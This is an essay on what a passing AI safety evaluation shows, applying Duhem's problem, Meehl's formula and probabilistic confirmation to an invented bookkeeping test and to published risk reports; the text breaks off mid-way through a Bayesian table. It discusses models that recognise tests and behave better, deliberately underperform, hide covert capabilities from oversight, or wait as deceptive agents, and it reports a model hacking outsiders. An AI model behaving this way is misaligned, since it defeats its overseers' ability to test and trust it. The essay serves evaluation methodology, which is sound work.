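# What a passing AI safety evaluation confirms: Duhem's problem and the assumptions behind the test

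## What a safety evaluation tests, and Duhem's problem

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to behave badly. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these evaluations, often before a model is released. They give the model a set of tasks, judge what it does, and compare the result with a limit they chose beforehand. A result inside the limit is a pass, which a developer may then cite as a reason to release the model.

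Nobody can test a model entirely on its own. The model responds to particular prompts and works with particular tools, and a person or program has to decide which responses count as harmful. A fault in the prompts, tools or grading can produce a good score. Philosophers of science call the general difficulty Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, his best-known philosophical claim is that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses. Duhem wanted to know what a physicist may conclude when a prediction fails. A passing evaluation is a prediction that came true, so his argument has to be adapted before it applies.

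### One evaluation from start to finish

In an invented example, a company has built a model, M, to keep the books of small firms. Before release, the company wants to know whether M falsifies records when that is the easy way to finish a job. Its evaluators write 200 scenarios, each with its own prompt. The prompt tells M that it is the bookkeeping assistant of a particular firm, that the month's accounts are due today, and that it must match payments to invoices and send the auditor a summary. In every scenario, one payment has no invoice. M can either report the gap or invent an invoice and close the books.

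M has tools for reading the firm's files, editing the ledger and sending email. The firm and its auditor exist only in a simulation on the evaluators' machines. A run ends when M sends its summary or after forty steps. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, the evaluators run each scenario five times, which gives them 1,000 transcripts. A grader, which can be a rule, a person or a model, then decides whether each output counts as safe. Here the grader is a second language model with a written rule to flag any run in which M entered an invoice that does not exist or hid the gap from the auditor. The score is the share of runs flagged, and the evaluators have set the pass line at 1 percent, or ten runs. The grader flags four runs, so M passes.

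The harness is everything in this example except M: the prompts, tools, simulated firm, step limit, software and grader. The evaluators use the 1,000 runs mainly to learn about M's disposition, meaning what it tends to do across a range of situations, including all the ones they never tried. Any inference from the four flags to that disposition depends on the harness.

They could have used nearly the same equipment to test capability instead. They would then tell M to falsify the ledger well enough to fool the firm's audit software, and would help it with hints, repeated attempts and perhaps some further training. This effort to draw out what a model can do is called elicitation. If M fooled the software in fewer than, say, 2 percent of attempts, they would record a pass, meaning that they had not found the dangerous ability. The original ledger test is a test of disposition, so a pass there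 means that M misbehaved very rarely or not at all.

A capability pass and a disposition pass are easy to confuse, since both are reported as a small percentage below a threshold. But M might be able to forge an invoice and not be inclined to, like an honest accountant. It might also be inclined to forge one but bad at it, in which case it would pass the capability test and still be a poor choice to manage a ledger. The two tests also differ in what their results can show. One properly checked success is enough to show that M has an ability, but no number of failures quite shows that it lacks one, since a better prompt might have brought it out. A disposition is measured as a rate, which depends on the situations the evaluators chose. A capability pass therefore depends most on the quality of the elicitation, while a disposition pass depends on how closely the test resembles real use and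 on M behaving in the test as it would outside it.

### Duhem's argument

In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (part II, chapter VI of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*), Duhem first describes how people usually picture a refutation. In this picture, a physicist who doubts a proposition derives a prediction from it and arranges the conditions under which the predicted phenomenon should occur. If it does not occur, the proposition is refuted. The procedure resembles a mathematician's reduction to absurdity, except that the contradiction is experimental rather than logical.

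An experimental prediction never follows only from the proposition being tested. Duhem gives an example from optics. F. E. Neumann had held that in polarized light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener derived from this that a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating dark and light bands parallel to a reflecting surface. He found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But his prediction also assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations, that they run at right angles to the ray, that their mean kinetic energy measures the intensity of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates that intensity. Such claims, which the prediction needs but the experiment doesn't test, are called auxiliary assumptions. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposition by measuring intensity by potential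 energy rather than kinetic energy.

Wiener's missing bands therefore showed that at least one of his premises was wrong, but not which one. A physicist who blames the proposition he set out to test is trusting all the others, and in Duhem's words "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the validity of his confidence."

Dethier, in *How to do things with theory*, identifies the key step in the argument, which is that the prediction follows from the auxiliary assumptions in the same sense as it follows from the hypothesis under test. Logic does not distinguish the premise that interests the experimenter from the others. On this view, the premises pass or fail as a group.

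Suppose the ledger test had flagged sixty runs. The company could conclude that M forges invoices, but the flags would also be compatible with the grader having mistaken ordinary correcting entries for forgeries. The company could suspect the grader instead, much as a defender of Neumann might suspect the photographic plate.

Duhem's summary makes two claims, which *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) numbers separately. The first is that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation, only a group of hypotheses. The second is that when the group fails, the experiment does not show which hypothesis needs changing. The first claim also applies when the group passes, so it is the one that matters for a passing safety evaluation.

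Duhem also rejected the idea of a crucial experiment, which is supposed to establish one theory by eliminating its only rival. Léon Foucault had found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, contrary to the prediction of Newton's particle theory, and François Arago took this as proof that light is a wave. Duhem objected that Foucault had tested two whole systems of optics rather than two isolated hypotheses. He also objected that the list of rivals was never complete. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, later treated light as an electrical disturbance, which Arago had not considered. Anyone who lists the ways M could have earned its score faces the same problem, because ruling out every explanation on the list does not rule out those nobody thought of.

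### Quine's wider thesis

Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine held different views, though textbooks often join their names in the term "Duhem–Quine thesis."

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked the idea that some statements are true purely by their meaning while others depend on fact. As part of this attack, he claimed that statements about the world meet experience "not individually but only as a corporate body." For Quine, that body is the whole of science, including mathematics and logic. He argued that when a prediction fails, we have wide latitude over what to revise, and that we can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere or, if need be, by pleading hallucination.

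Duhem's own thesis was much narrower. He confined it to physics and exempted physiology, where an experimenter can cut a nerve root and see which movements stop. He did allow that a physiologist who uses a thermometer is trusting the physicist's theories. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, thinks Duhem was right to limit his thesis but wrong to make the limit a single science. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses belongs to physics, yet enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it more or less directly. The thesis can also apply outside physics, as it does to some safety evaluations. A person who reads one transcript and finds a forged invoice is close to the position of the physiologist who cuts a nerve root. But a grader model that reads a thousand transcripts is an instrument, like the thermometer, and using its results means trusting some account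 of how it works.

Gillies also rejects Quine's estimate of how many hypotheses are tested together. When John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated the orbit of Uranus and found that it disagreed with observation, their premises included Newton's laws and assumptions about the masses and number of the planets, but not unrelated claims such as that bees make honey from nectar. They kept Newton's laws, revised the number of planets, and so predicted Neptune. Le Verrier tried to explain a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but no one could find it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it. The two anomalies had much the same form, and logic alone could not show which premise was wrong in each case.

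Duhem thought such cases are distinguished by what he called good sense. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light for years by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not force him to give it up, but it would have been unreasonable to go on defending it. Quine has no counterpart to good sense beyond some brief appeals to pragmatism. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, likewise argues that Duhem never held that one can always save any hypothesis by adjustments elsewhere, although Adolf Grünbaum and others read him that way.

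Evaluators need Duhem's version. The ledger test puts in question only a grader, some prompts, a simulation and a few beliefs about how models behave, so evaluators can at least list them. If it put all human knowledge in question, they could do nothing about it.

### Meehl's formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl worked out what goes on such a list. His field had many theories that passed their tests and few that anyone could rely on, and Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, analysed a test as an inference from five premises:

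(T · At · Cp · Ai · Cn) → (O1 ⊃ O2)

The dots stand for "and", the arrow for "entails", and the horseshoe for "if … then". If the theory and the assumptions joined to it are all true, anyone who observes O1 should also observe O2.

| Term | Meaning | In the ledger test |
|---|---|---|
| T | The theory of interest | M seldom falsifies records in the firms it will serve |
| At | Auxiliary theories about the subject matter | A model inclined to forge invoices will do so when one is missing and the books are due; conduct in the 200 scenarios resembles conduct in real firms |
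| Cp | All else being equal: nothing further pushes the result systematically one way | M does not recognise the test and behave better because of it |
| Ai | The instruments of control and observation | The grader recognises a forged invoice; the simulated ledger and email work |
| Cn | The particular conditions | The evaluators ran the version of M that the company will sell, through all 200 scenarios, five times each, as they report |
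| O1, O2 | The observations | O1: M goes through the 1,000 runs. O2: the grader flags ten or fewer |

The borders between the terms are not sharp. If an evaluator has never considered whether models recognise tests, her assumption about it is an unexamined part of Cp. Once she has considered it, she can state the assumption as an auxiliary theory and test it.

In a second 1990 paper, *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl illustrates the all-else-equal clause with an example that also fits the ledger test. A psychologist wants to make students anxious, so she falsely tells them they got an F on an exam, then measures how much they want company. But an A student may not believe her, or may get angry at the marker's incompetence, and the anger may suppress the response she is measuring. The psychologist carried out the manipulation as planned,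 but it did not affect that student as the theory required. A model that does not believe its simulated auditor is real is rather like the A student who does not believe the grade.

Meehl adds that in his field each auxiliary assumption is often about as doubtful as the theory itself, so the chance that all of them are true may be lower than the chance that the theory is. Whether this also holds for AI evaluation is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from one harness to another.

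We shouldn't expect the auxiliaries to be exactly true, and Dethier objects to the whole Duhemian picture on this ground. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, experimenters tested Newton's universal gravity against Christiaan Huygens's rival theory by comparing how long a pendulum had to be, at different places on the globe, for each swing to take one second. They relied on the equation a = 4π²l/T², which links acceleration to the pendulum's length l and period T. The equation is false because it ignores the width of the swing, but the error is negligible for small swings. Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings small, and the test was a good one. Dethier concludes that auxiliaries are more like tools than premises and should be judged by whether they are reliable for the job. This is a good point about the ledger test, but it changes the assumption more than it removes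 the problem. The evaluators can accept that the grader sometimes errs, but they must still assume that it errs seldom enough, on transcripts like these, for four flags to mean roughly what they appear to mean, and this weaker assumption can also be false.

### From blame to credit

Duhem's physicist has to interpret a failed prediction, while the evaluators have to interpret a successful one. Their prediction that M would pass came from the entire conjunction, so the pass supports the conjunction and not T alone, even though it is natural to conclude that M is honest. Cabot (2021), in *Le holisme de Duhem contre la thèse de Duhem-Quine*, points out that, logically, a positive result corroborates the hypothesis together with its auxiliaries, just as a negative result counts against them together.

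In one respect, credit for a pass is harder to assign than blame for a failure. As a handout by Meehl (2003) explains, "If p then q; not q; therefore not p" is valid, but "If p then q; q; therefore p" is not. So a failing score entails that at least one of the five premises is false, but a passing score does not entail that T is true, or even that at least one of the five is true.

Suppose M falsifies the books in 8 percent of runs, or 80 runs out of 1,000. If the grader catches only one forgery in twenty, it flags four runs.

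Or suppose that the grader is perfect, but that in 190 of the 200 scenarios the missing invoice is so trivial that reporting it has no downside for M, and M never forges one. The ten scenarios with real pressure give 50 runs, and M forges an invoice in 8 percent of them, which is four. Or suppose that all the scenarios apply real pressure, but M identifies 950 of the runs as tests and forges nothing in those. The other 50 runs again produce four flags. In the case the company hopes for, M never forges anything and the grader was wrong four times. All of these combinations predict the score that the evaluators got, but M is safe to sell only in the last.

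Running the test more times makes it less likely that a model passes by luck, but it doesn't correct a faulty grader. Had the evaluators stopped after twenty runs, a model that forges invoices in 8 percent of runs would have had about a 19 percent chance of producing no forgeries. Over a thousand runs, that chance is negligible. A grader that cannot recognise a forged invoice will still miss forgeries at the same rate in the extra runs.

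Meehl added a condition to his formula that, without the theory, the probability of O2 given O1 should be small. A forecaster earns some belief by correctly naming the five days it will rain next April, but not by predicting that it will rain at some point that month. The ledger test meets this condition only if a dishonest M would probably have collected more than ten flags, which depends on the harness. Philosophers disagree about how far the confirmation from a pass can be divided among the premises, and some deny that it can be divided at all.

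### Two directions of failure

In each rival explanation above where M is a forger, a false auxiliary assumption lowered the score towards a pass. False auxiliary assumptions can also raise the score. For example, a grader might flag honest correcting entries, or a scenario might be so badly worded that an innocent answer reads like concealment.

An auxiliary assumption fails toward a pass if a passing score is more likely when the assumption is false, and toward a fail if a failing score is more likely when it is false. Meehl came close to this distinction when he listed ten factors that confuse the research record in psychology. He observed that about half of them make good theories look bad, the other half tend to make poor theories look good, and at least one can do either. The step limit in the ledger test can also do either, because M may reach the forty-step limit before it forges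 anything or before it mentions the gap to the auditor.

The distinction matters because a pass is evidence about the harness as well as the model, and it counts against one kind of grader error but usually in favor of the other. A grader that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest runs would have flagged about fifty, even if M had never forged an invoice. The actual grader flagged four, so the pass is rather good evidence that it is not overeager in that way. If the grader instead misses nineteen forgeries in twenty, we would expect four flags from a dishonest M and few or none from an honest one. The pass therefore gives no reason to think that the grader is good at catching forgeries, and usually gives some reason to suspect that it is not. How much reason depends on how likely M was to forge invoices in the first place.

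Evaluators who follow ordinary good practice may make the imbalance worse. Meehl, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, described how scientists defend a theory whose prediction has failed. They may doubt the report, the instruments, the all-else-equal clause or the auxiliary theories, and as a last resort the outlying parts of the theory itself, but they avoid blaming its core. He thought this was rational when the theory had a strong record. A company that believes in its model will respond to a failing score in the same way. It will look for reasons why the grader flagged too much, and if it finds any, it will rightly repair the grader and rerun the test. A passing score prompts no such search. After a few rounds, most of the faults that cause false failures will be gone, because each one led to a bad result that the company investigated. A grader that overlooks forged invoices produces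 no such result, so nobody has had a reason to inspect it.

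## The view that a pass supports only the whole set of assumptions

When M passed the ledger test with four flags in 1,000 runs, the company was relying on a set of beliefs about M, the grader and the simulation. On one view, the pass supports only the set as a whole, and no conclusion can be drawn about M alone. Philosophers call this position holism.

### Two forms of holism

Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, distinguishes two versions of holism. Nondistributive holists hold that evidence confirms or disconfirms only whole conjunctions, not the individual claims in them. On this view, the four flags raise the probability of the conjunction that M is honest, the grader works, and the simulation is realistic, but they neither confirm nor disconfirm the claim that M is honest. Distributive holists hold that evidence also bears on the individual claims,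 but affects all of them alike. In the weak version, the claims all gain or all lose support, and in the strong version they also do so by the same amount.

The best case for holism starts from the rival explanations of M's score. M may be honest, or it may be a forger that got past a poor grader or recognised most of the tests. If each explanation predicts the score equally well, the score isn't evidence for one over the others. The company may still prefer the explanation in which M is honest, but it must have some other reason, perhaps that the developers trust their training methods or that rebuilding the grader would take a month. According to Sober, holists grant that scientists often treat hypotheses and auxiliary assumptions differently, but they attribute this to considerations such as simplicity and conservatism, which they do not regard as evidence.

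A holist can agree that somebody should read the transcripts and still deny that this escapes the problem. An evaluator who reads fifty of the thousand transcripts and finds no forged invoice has run a second test, which assumes that she can recognise a forgery in this format and that the fifty are typical of the thousand. She has replaced one set of assumptions with another, but this may be a big improvement, because the new assumptions can be much easier to believe.

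If nondistributive holism is right, passing a safety evaluation gives a company no reason to release its model M, however good the test was. A physicist who tests a theory of light together with a theory of photographic plates will go on using both, but the company tests M together with a grader, a simulated auditor and 200 scenarios, and then sells M without them. On this view, the pass doesn't support M by itself.

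Distributive holists avoid that result, but they have to count a pass as evidence for assumptions it doesn't support. Suppose a software fault has disconnected the grader from the transcripts, so that it flags nothing and M passes with a score of zero. An evaluator who doesn't know about the fault ought to find the zero slightly suspicious, since a disconnected grader would guarantee it. But a distributive holist who counts the zero in M's favour must also count it as evidence that the grader works. Sober's own counterexample, which uses a tuberculosis test and the mathematics of likelihood, is meant to refute both versions of holism.

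### Who checks a good result?

Holism describes fairly well how people choose which assumption to examine after an evaluation. If the evidence doesn't determine the choice, their expectations will, so a company that believes in its model investigates bad scores and leaves good ones alone. Holists call this tendency conservatism. It is caused by surprise, and a pass can be surprising too. If evaluators had deliberately trained M to forge invoices and it then passed, they would check the grader first.

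There is some evidence that developers behave this way, though it is thin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. One concerns incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that these were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration may well have been real, but blaming the harness is a defence that Duhem's argument always leaves open, and a company seems very unlikely to tell Congress that a good score was a consequence of misconfiguration.

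The other case comes from Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It based this argument partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety arguments, reviewed this part of the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer (METR 2026). The error appears to have helped Anthropic's argument that the model could not yet do this work. METR also thought the sample was too small, and a single answer matters more in a small sample.

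Two cases from one company do not show how common the pattern is, and such cases are easier to find when a company publishes its reasoning. To measure the pattern, someone would have to use a developer's records to compare how often its staff inspected the harness after good results and after bad ones.

### Declare and justify

Regulators could take the choice of what to examine away from the developer. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and defend every important assumption behind their evaluations. They come closer to holism than anyone else in this debate over AI policy, because they make the inference from a pass depend on a whole list of assumptions. They are not holists, however, because they think outside evidence can support some assumptions individually. They object that nobody has such evidence yet for others.

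Barnett and Thiergart examine capability evaluations, in which developers work out how a model could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, and try to get the model to perform them. If it can't, the developers infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind this inference for models that already exist. They assess each assumption separately for misuse, where a malicious person uses the model, and for autonomy, where the model causes harm on its own.

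The evaluators must first have thought of every relevant way the model could do harm. For misuse, this means finding every route that malicious people would find. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators working with domain experts may be able to justify the claim that they have done so, although attackers with the resources of a state would make this harder. The claim is more difficult to justify for an autonomous system, because the system may notice routes that no human has considered.

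The proxy tasks must also be valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy can't succeed at the dangerous task. In the capability version of the ledger test, fooling the audit software stands in for defrauding a firm. This proxy is invalid if M can't fool the software but can persuade the auditor not to run it. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption of validity may be justifiable for misuse, provided that the evaluators understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They don't see how to justify it for an autonomous system, which might cause harm by some inhuman method that needs no skill at the proxy.

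Finally, the evaluators must have elicited the model's abilities adequately. When testing for misuse, they can gain an advantage over attackers by using a version without safety training and training it further, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If they still can't bring out the ability, most attackers probably can't either. When testing for autonomy, they have no human attacker to outdo, so they need to get close to the limit of what the model can do. They may fail because they don't know the best methods or because the model is deliberately underperforming, and Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim of success.

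In each misuse case, the justification depends on the evaluators being at least as resourceful as the people who might misuse the model. This standard is demanding, but evaluators can find out roughly what those people know and what equipment they have. No comparable standard exists for a model acting alone, so it makes sense that the verdicts differ.

A failure of any of the three assumptions makes a pass more likely, though Barnett and Thiergart do not mention this. The evaluators might overlook a route to harm, choose a proxy that the model can bypass, or elicit its abilities weakly. The definition of a valid proxy covers only errors in this direction. A proxy might also be much easier than the dangerous task, in which case a harmless model could succeed at it and raise a false alarm, but Barnett and Thiergart do not ask developers to rule this out. Developers don't need to do so after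 a pass, because the model couldn't do even the easy task. It is therefore better to concentrate on checking the assumptions whose failure would have produced the pass, whereas a strict holist would have to treat them all alike.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions that developers make when they use current results to plan for future models. The usual plan is to watch for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop once a precursor appears. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated programs with hidden back doors, but nobody can yet rigorously justify such an ordering in general. The plan also requires a gap between the two abilities, measured in the computing power used for training, wide enough to run a test in between. Barnett and Thiergart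 point out that no method exists for predicting how wide the gap will be, or even whether there will be one.

Under their proposal, developers would publish the assumptions with a justification for each, unless publishing them would be dangerous, and third-party experts would assess them. Regulation could then forbid further development if the evaluations reveal a sufficiently high probability of danger, if the developer has supplied no list of assumptions, or if the experts find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

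Barnett and Thiergart believed in 2024 that nobody could justify several of the assumptions about autonomous systems. A regulator who agreed with them and applied their rule would have had to stop the development of high-risk systems immediately. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to argue that the assumptions are better supported than Barnett and Thiergart believed, or that regulators should accept a lower standard of proof.

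### What developers declare now

Anthropic now declares its assumptions much more fully than it once did. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July, including one it used only internally. The section on misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, consists of an argument in eight numbered claims, followed by four limitations.

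Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain its models. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing about it. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a short statement of Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption.

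Setting the argument out like this shows that the support for Claim 3 depends partly on Claim 1, which a list of test scores would not show. Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately used bad training processes, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. It calls the misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these reasons and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. Several weak reasons can make a strong case together only if they are at least partly independent. Much of the support here comes from Anthropic not having seen severe misalignment, which is weak evidence if a model could have concealed it. If Claim 1 is false, several of the reasons for Claim 3 therefore weaken together.

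In the four limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that its argument could be wrong in specific ways. Models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also accepts that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that some misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In each case, evidence that looked reassuring would have misled the company.

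METR had assessed Anthropic's arguments about misaligned models before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though some parts would have benefited from more analysis.

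METR also reviewed the August argument about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. Mowshowitz summarised the outcome in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low."

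A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, as METR did in its review of the February report on automated research. METR thought that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that models could greatly speed up AI research before they fully automated it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, namely the results of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

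METR examined the parts of the argument separately, found one piece of evidence nearly worthless, and kept the conclusion on other grounds, which is hard to describe in holist terms. Those other grounds also depend on assumptions. For example, the lack of public reports is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the automation and announced it.

METR has since examined the same subject with much better access, including a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, Anthropic had wrongly treated them as below the threshold, and the low risk must have had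 some explanation other than a correct pass.

Outside review therefore helps, but the public still has to take something on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's companion study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, reports that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider has to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and Anthropic can see. Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold dangerous details, although their example was information that might help malicious people.

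Anthropic has moved away from committing to halt. Calvin's list also includes the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. As Mowshowitz presents the complaint, this version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. So Anthropic now declares many of its assumptions, but it doesn't have to stop if one of them is unjustified.

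The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with validity more directly. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to making their evaluations of the most powerful models internally valid (sound within the test), externally valid (applicable to conditions outside it), and reproducible. They also commit to eliciting a model's abilities well enough to reduce the risk that it underperforms, whether by accident or on purpose. These commitments cover much of what Barnett and Thiergart say about proxies and elicitation. They do not specify how much evidence of validity is enough, which is the difficulty Barnett and Thiergart started from in the case of autonomous systems.

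### What a list can't do

A developer can list the right assumption without finding out how much depends on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this complaint about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports how often the model seems to recognise that it is in a test, but gives little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. The model's good results need no adjustment if recognition changes nothing, but they may be very weak evidence if it changes a great deal.

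The list will also never be complete. Duhem objected to crucial experiments because a physicist can't count all the possible rivals to a theory, and the same objection applies to Claim 7 of the August report. Anthropic describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and those are the ones it could think of. Careful people who look for a ninth pathway and don't find one have learned something. But their search is also a kind of test, and flaws in it also make a pass more likely, because people with poor imaginations could miss a ninth pathway and report the same eight.

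An incomplete list of assumptions is still useful. Most successful science relies on assumptions that nobody has written down. A missing assumption matters here only if its failure could have produced the good score, so a reviewer challenging a pass can ignore much of what might have gone wrong.

A cautious reader may prefer to draw a narrower conclusion from a pass. Barnett and Thiergart hold that, where developers haven't justified the assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities "beyond the specific tests." On this view, the ledger score describes what M did in 1,000 runs and supports no forecast about real firms. But the score covers only what the grader flagged, so the company must assume that the grader works before it can conclude from four flags that M forged an invoice in only a handful of runs. A reader who makes no assumptions can conclude only that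 one program flagged another's output four times.

The narrower position also doesn't help the company with its decision, since customers want M to keep the books of real firms, not the 200 imaginary ones. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run evaluations even when the assumptions lack justification, because the results can still be informative. They object only to using such results to argue that a system is safe.

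Despite this caution, good behaviour in a test can still be evidence of a good disposition. A model trying to deceive its testers would also behave well, but a model that forges invoices out of carelessness, or whenever a deadline is close, would probably have failed a decent test, so a pass is evidence against those possibilities. If good behaviour in a test never counted as evidence of a good disposition, a company that had run a demanding evaluation would be treated the same as one that had run none, and companies would have much less reason to run demanding evaluations.

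The rule would also have to apply outside tests. A deceptive model might behave well with real customers for its first ten years while it waited for a better opportunity, so a clean record in deployment would have to count for nothing too. Employers still give weight to a bookkeeper's clean record, even though they know the bookkeeper could be an embezzler waiting for a richer client. They may also ask whether anyone audited the books.

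Discounting a result requires a reason that applies to the particular test. Suppose the evaluators write some forgeries, mix them with M's transcripts, and find that the grader misses half the forgeries. They then have a reason to trust the four flags less, and some idea of how much less.

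## The view that credit for a pass can be divided by probability

A grader that misses half the forgeries makes M's four flags weaker evidence of honesty, and probability theory can measure how much weaker. Philosophers have also used it to divide the credit for a result between the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions, which holists say is impossible. Likelihoodists only compare how probable the result is under each rival claim. Bayesians also give each claim a probability before the result (the prior) and calculate what it should be afterwards (the posterior).

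### Sober's two tuberculosis kits

Sober's counterexample to holism, in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, concerns a medical test. A company in Madison and another in Middleton each develop a tuberculosis test kit and try it on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not. Someone then tests a patient called Newman without knowing which company made the kit. Sober mostly discusses a positive result, but his figures also cover a negative one. A negative result corresponds to a pass, because in both cases the test has found nothing wrong.

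| Negative results per 1,000 people | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 3 | 10 |
| People without tuberculosis | 998 | 995 |

With the Madison kit, a negative result is 998/3, or about 333, times more probable if Newman is healthy than if he is ill. With the Middleton kit, it is 995/10, or about 100, times more probable. Each figure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Likelihoodists use these ratios to measure the strength of evidence. The negative result strongly favours the hypothesis that Newman is healthy, whichever kit was used.

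The same result is much weaker evidence about the kit. If Newman is healthy, the ratio is 998 to 995 in favour of Madison, which is almost even. If he is ill, it is 10 to 3 in favour of Middleton, because the Middleton kit misses more cases. Nobody knows yet whether Newman is ill, so the result doesn't favour either company.

One case like this is enough to refute holism, and the ledger test is a close parallel. If M is honest, its pass is almost no evidence about whether the harness can catch a forger. If M is a forger, its pass is evidence that the harness misses forgeries.

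Sober admits that the set-up is somewhat artificial, since people who run a medical test usually know who made it. But they have only estimates of its error rates, so he works through that case too. Newman's result gives a slight reason to revise the estimates, because he is one person added to the 2,000 in the trial. It is much stronger evidence about his health. If the company had tried its kit on only twenty people, his result would have given more reason to revise the estimates. A grader whose error rates come from twenty hand-checked transcripts is closer to that situation.

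Sober thinks holism is sometimes right. Suppose someone seems to see a printed page. Perhaps there is a page and her senses are working, or there is a salami and an evil demon is making salamis look like pages. Both combinations predict the same experience, so comparing their likelihoods can't separate them. Sober regards such cases as rare exceptions in science, but there is an obvious one in safety evaluation. M could be honest and the harness working, or M could be dishonest and the harness unable to detect dishonesty. Both combinations predict a pass, so the company can't determine which it has from the likelihoods alone.

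### Dividing the credit for one pass

Bayesians can say something about that pair because they start with a probability for each combination. Let H be the claim that M lacks the bad disposition, here a tendency to forge invoices. Let A be the claim that the harness would expose the disposition if M had it. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

The company gives H a prior of 0.70 and A a prior of 0.80. It treats the two as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other, and it can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each combination. If the harness works, M passes with probability 0.95 if it is honest and 0.10 if it is dishonest. If the harness is broken, M passes with probability 0.95 either way.

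| Combination | Prior | Chance of a pass | Prior × chance | Posterior after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.532 | 0.71 |
| H, but not A | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.133 | 0.18 |
| A, but not H | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.746 | 1.00 |

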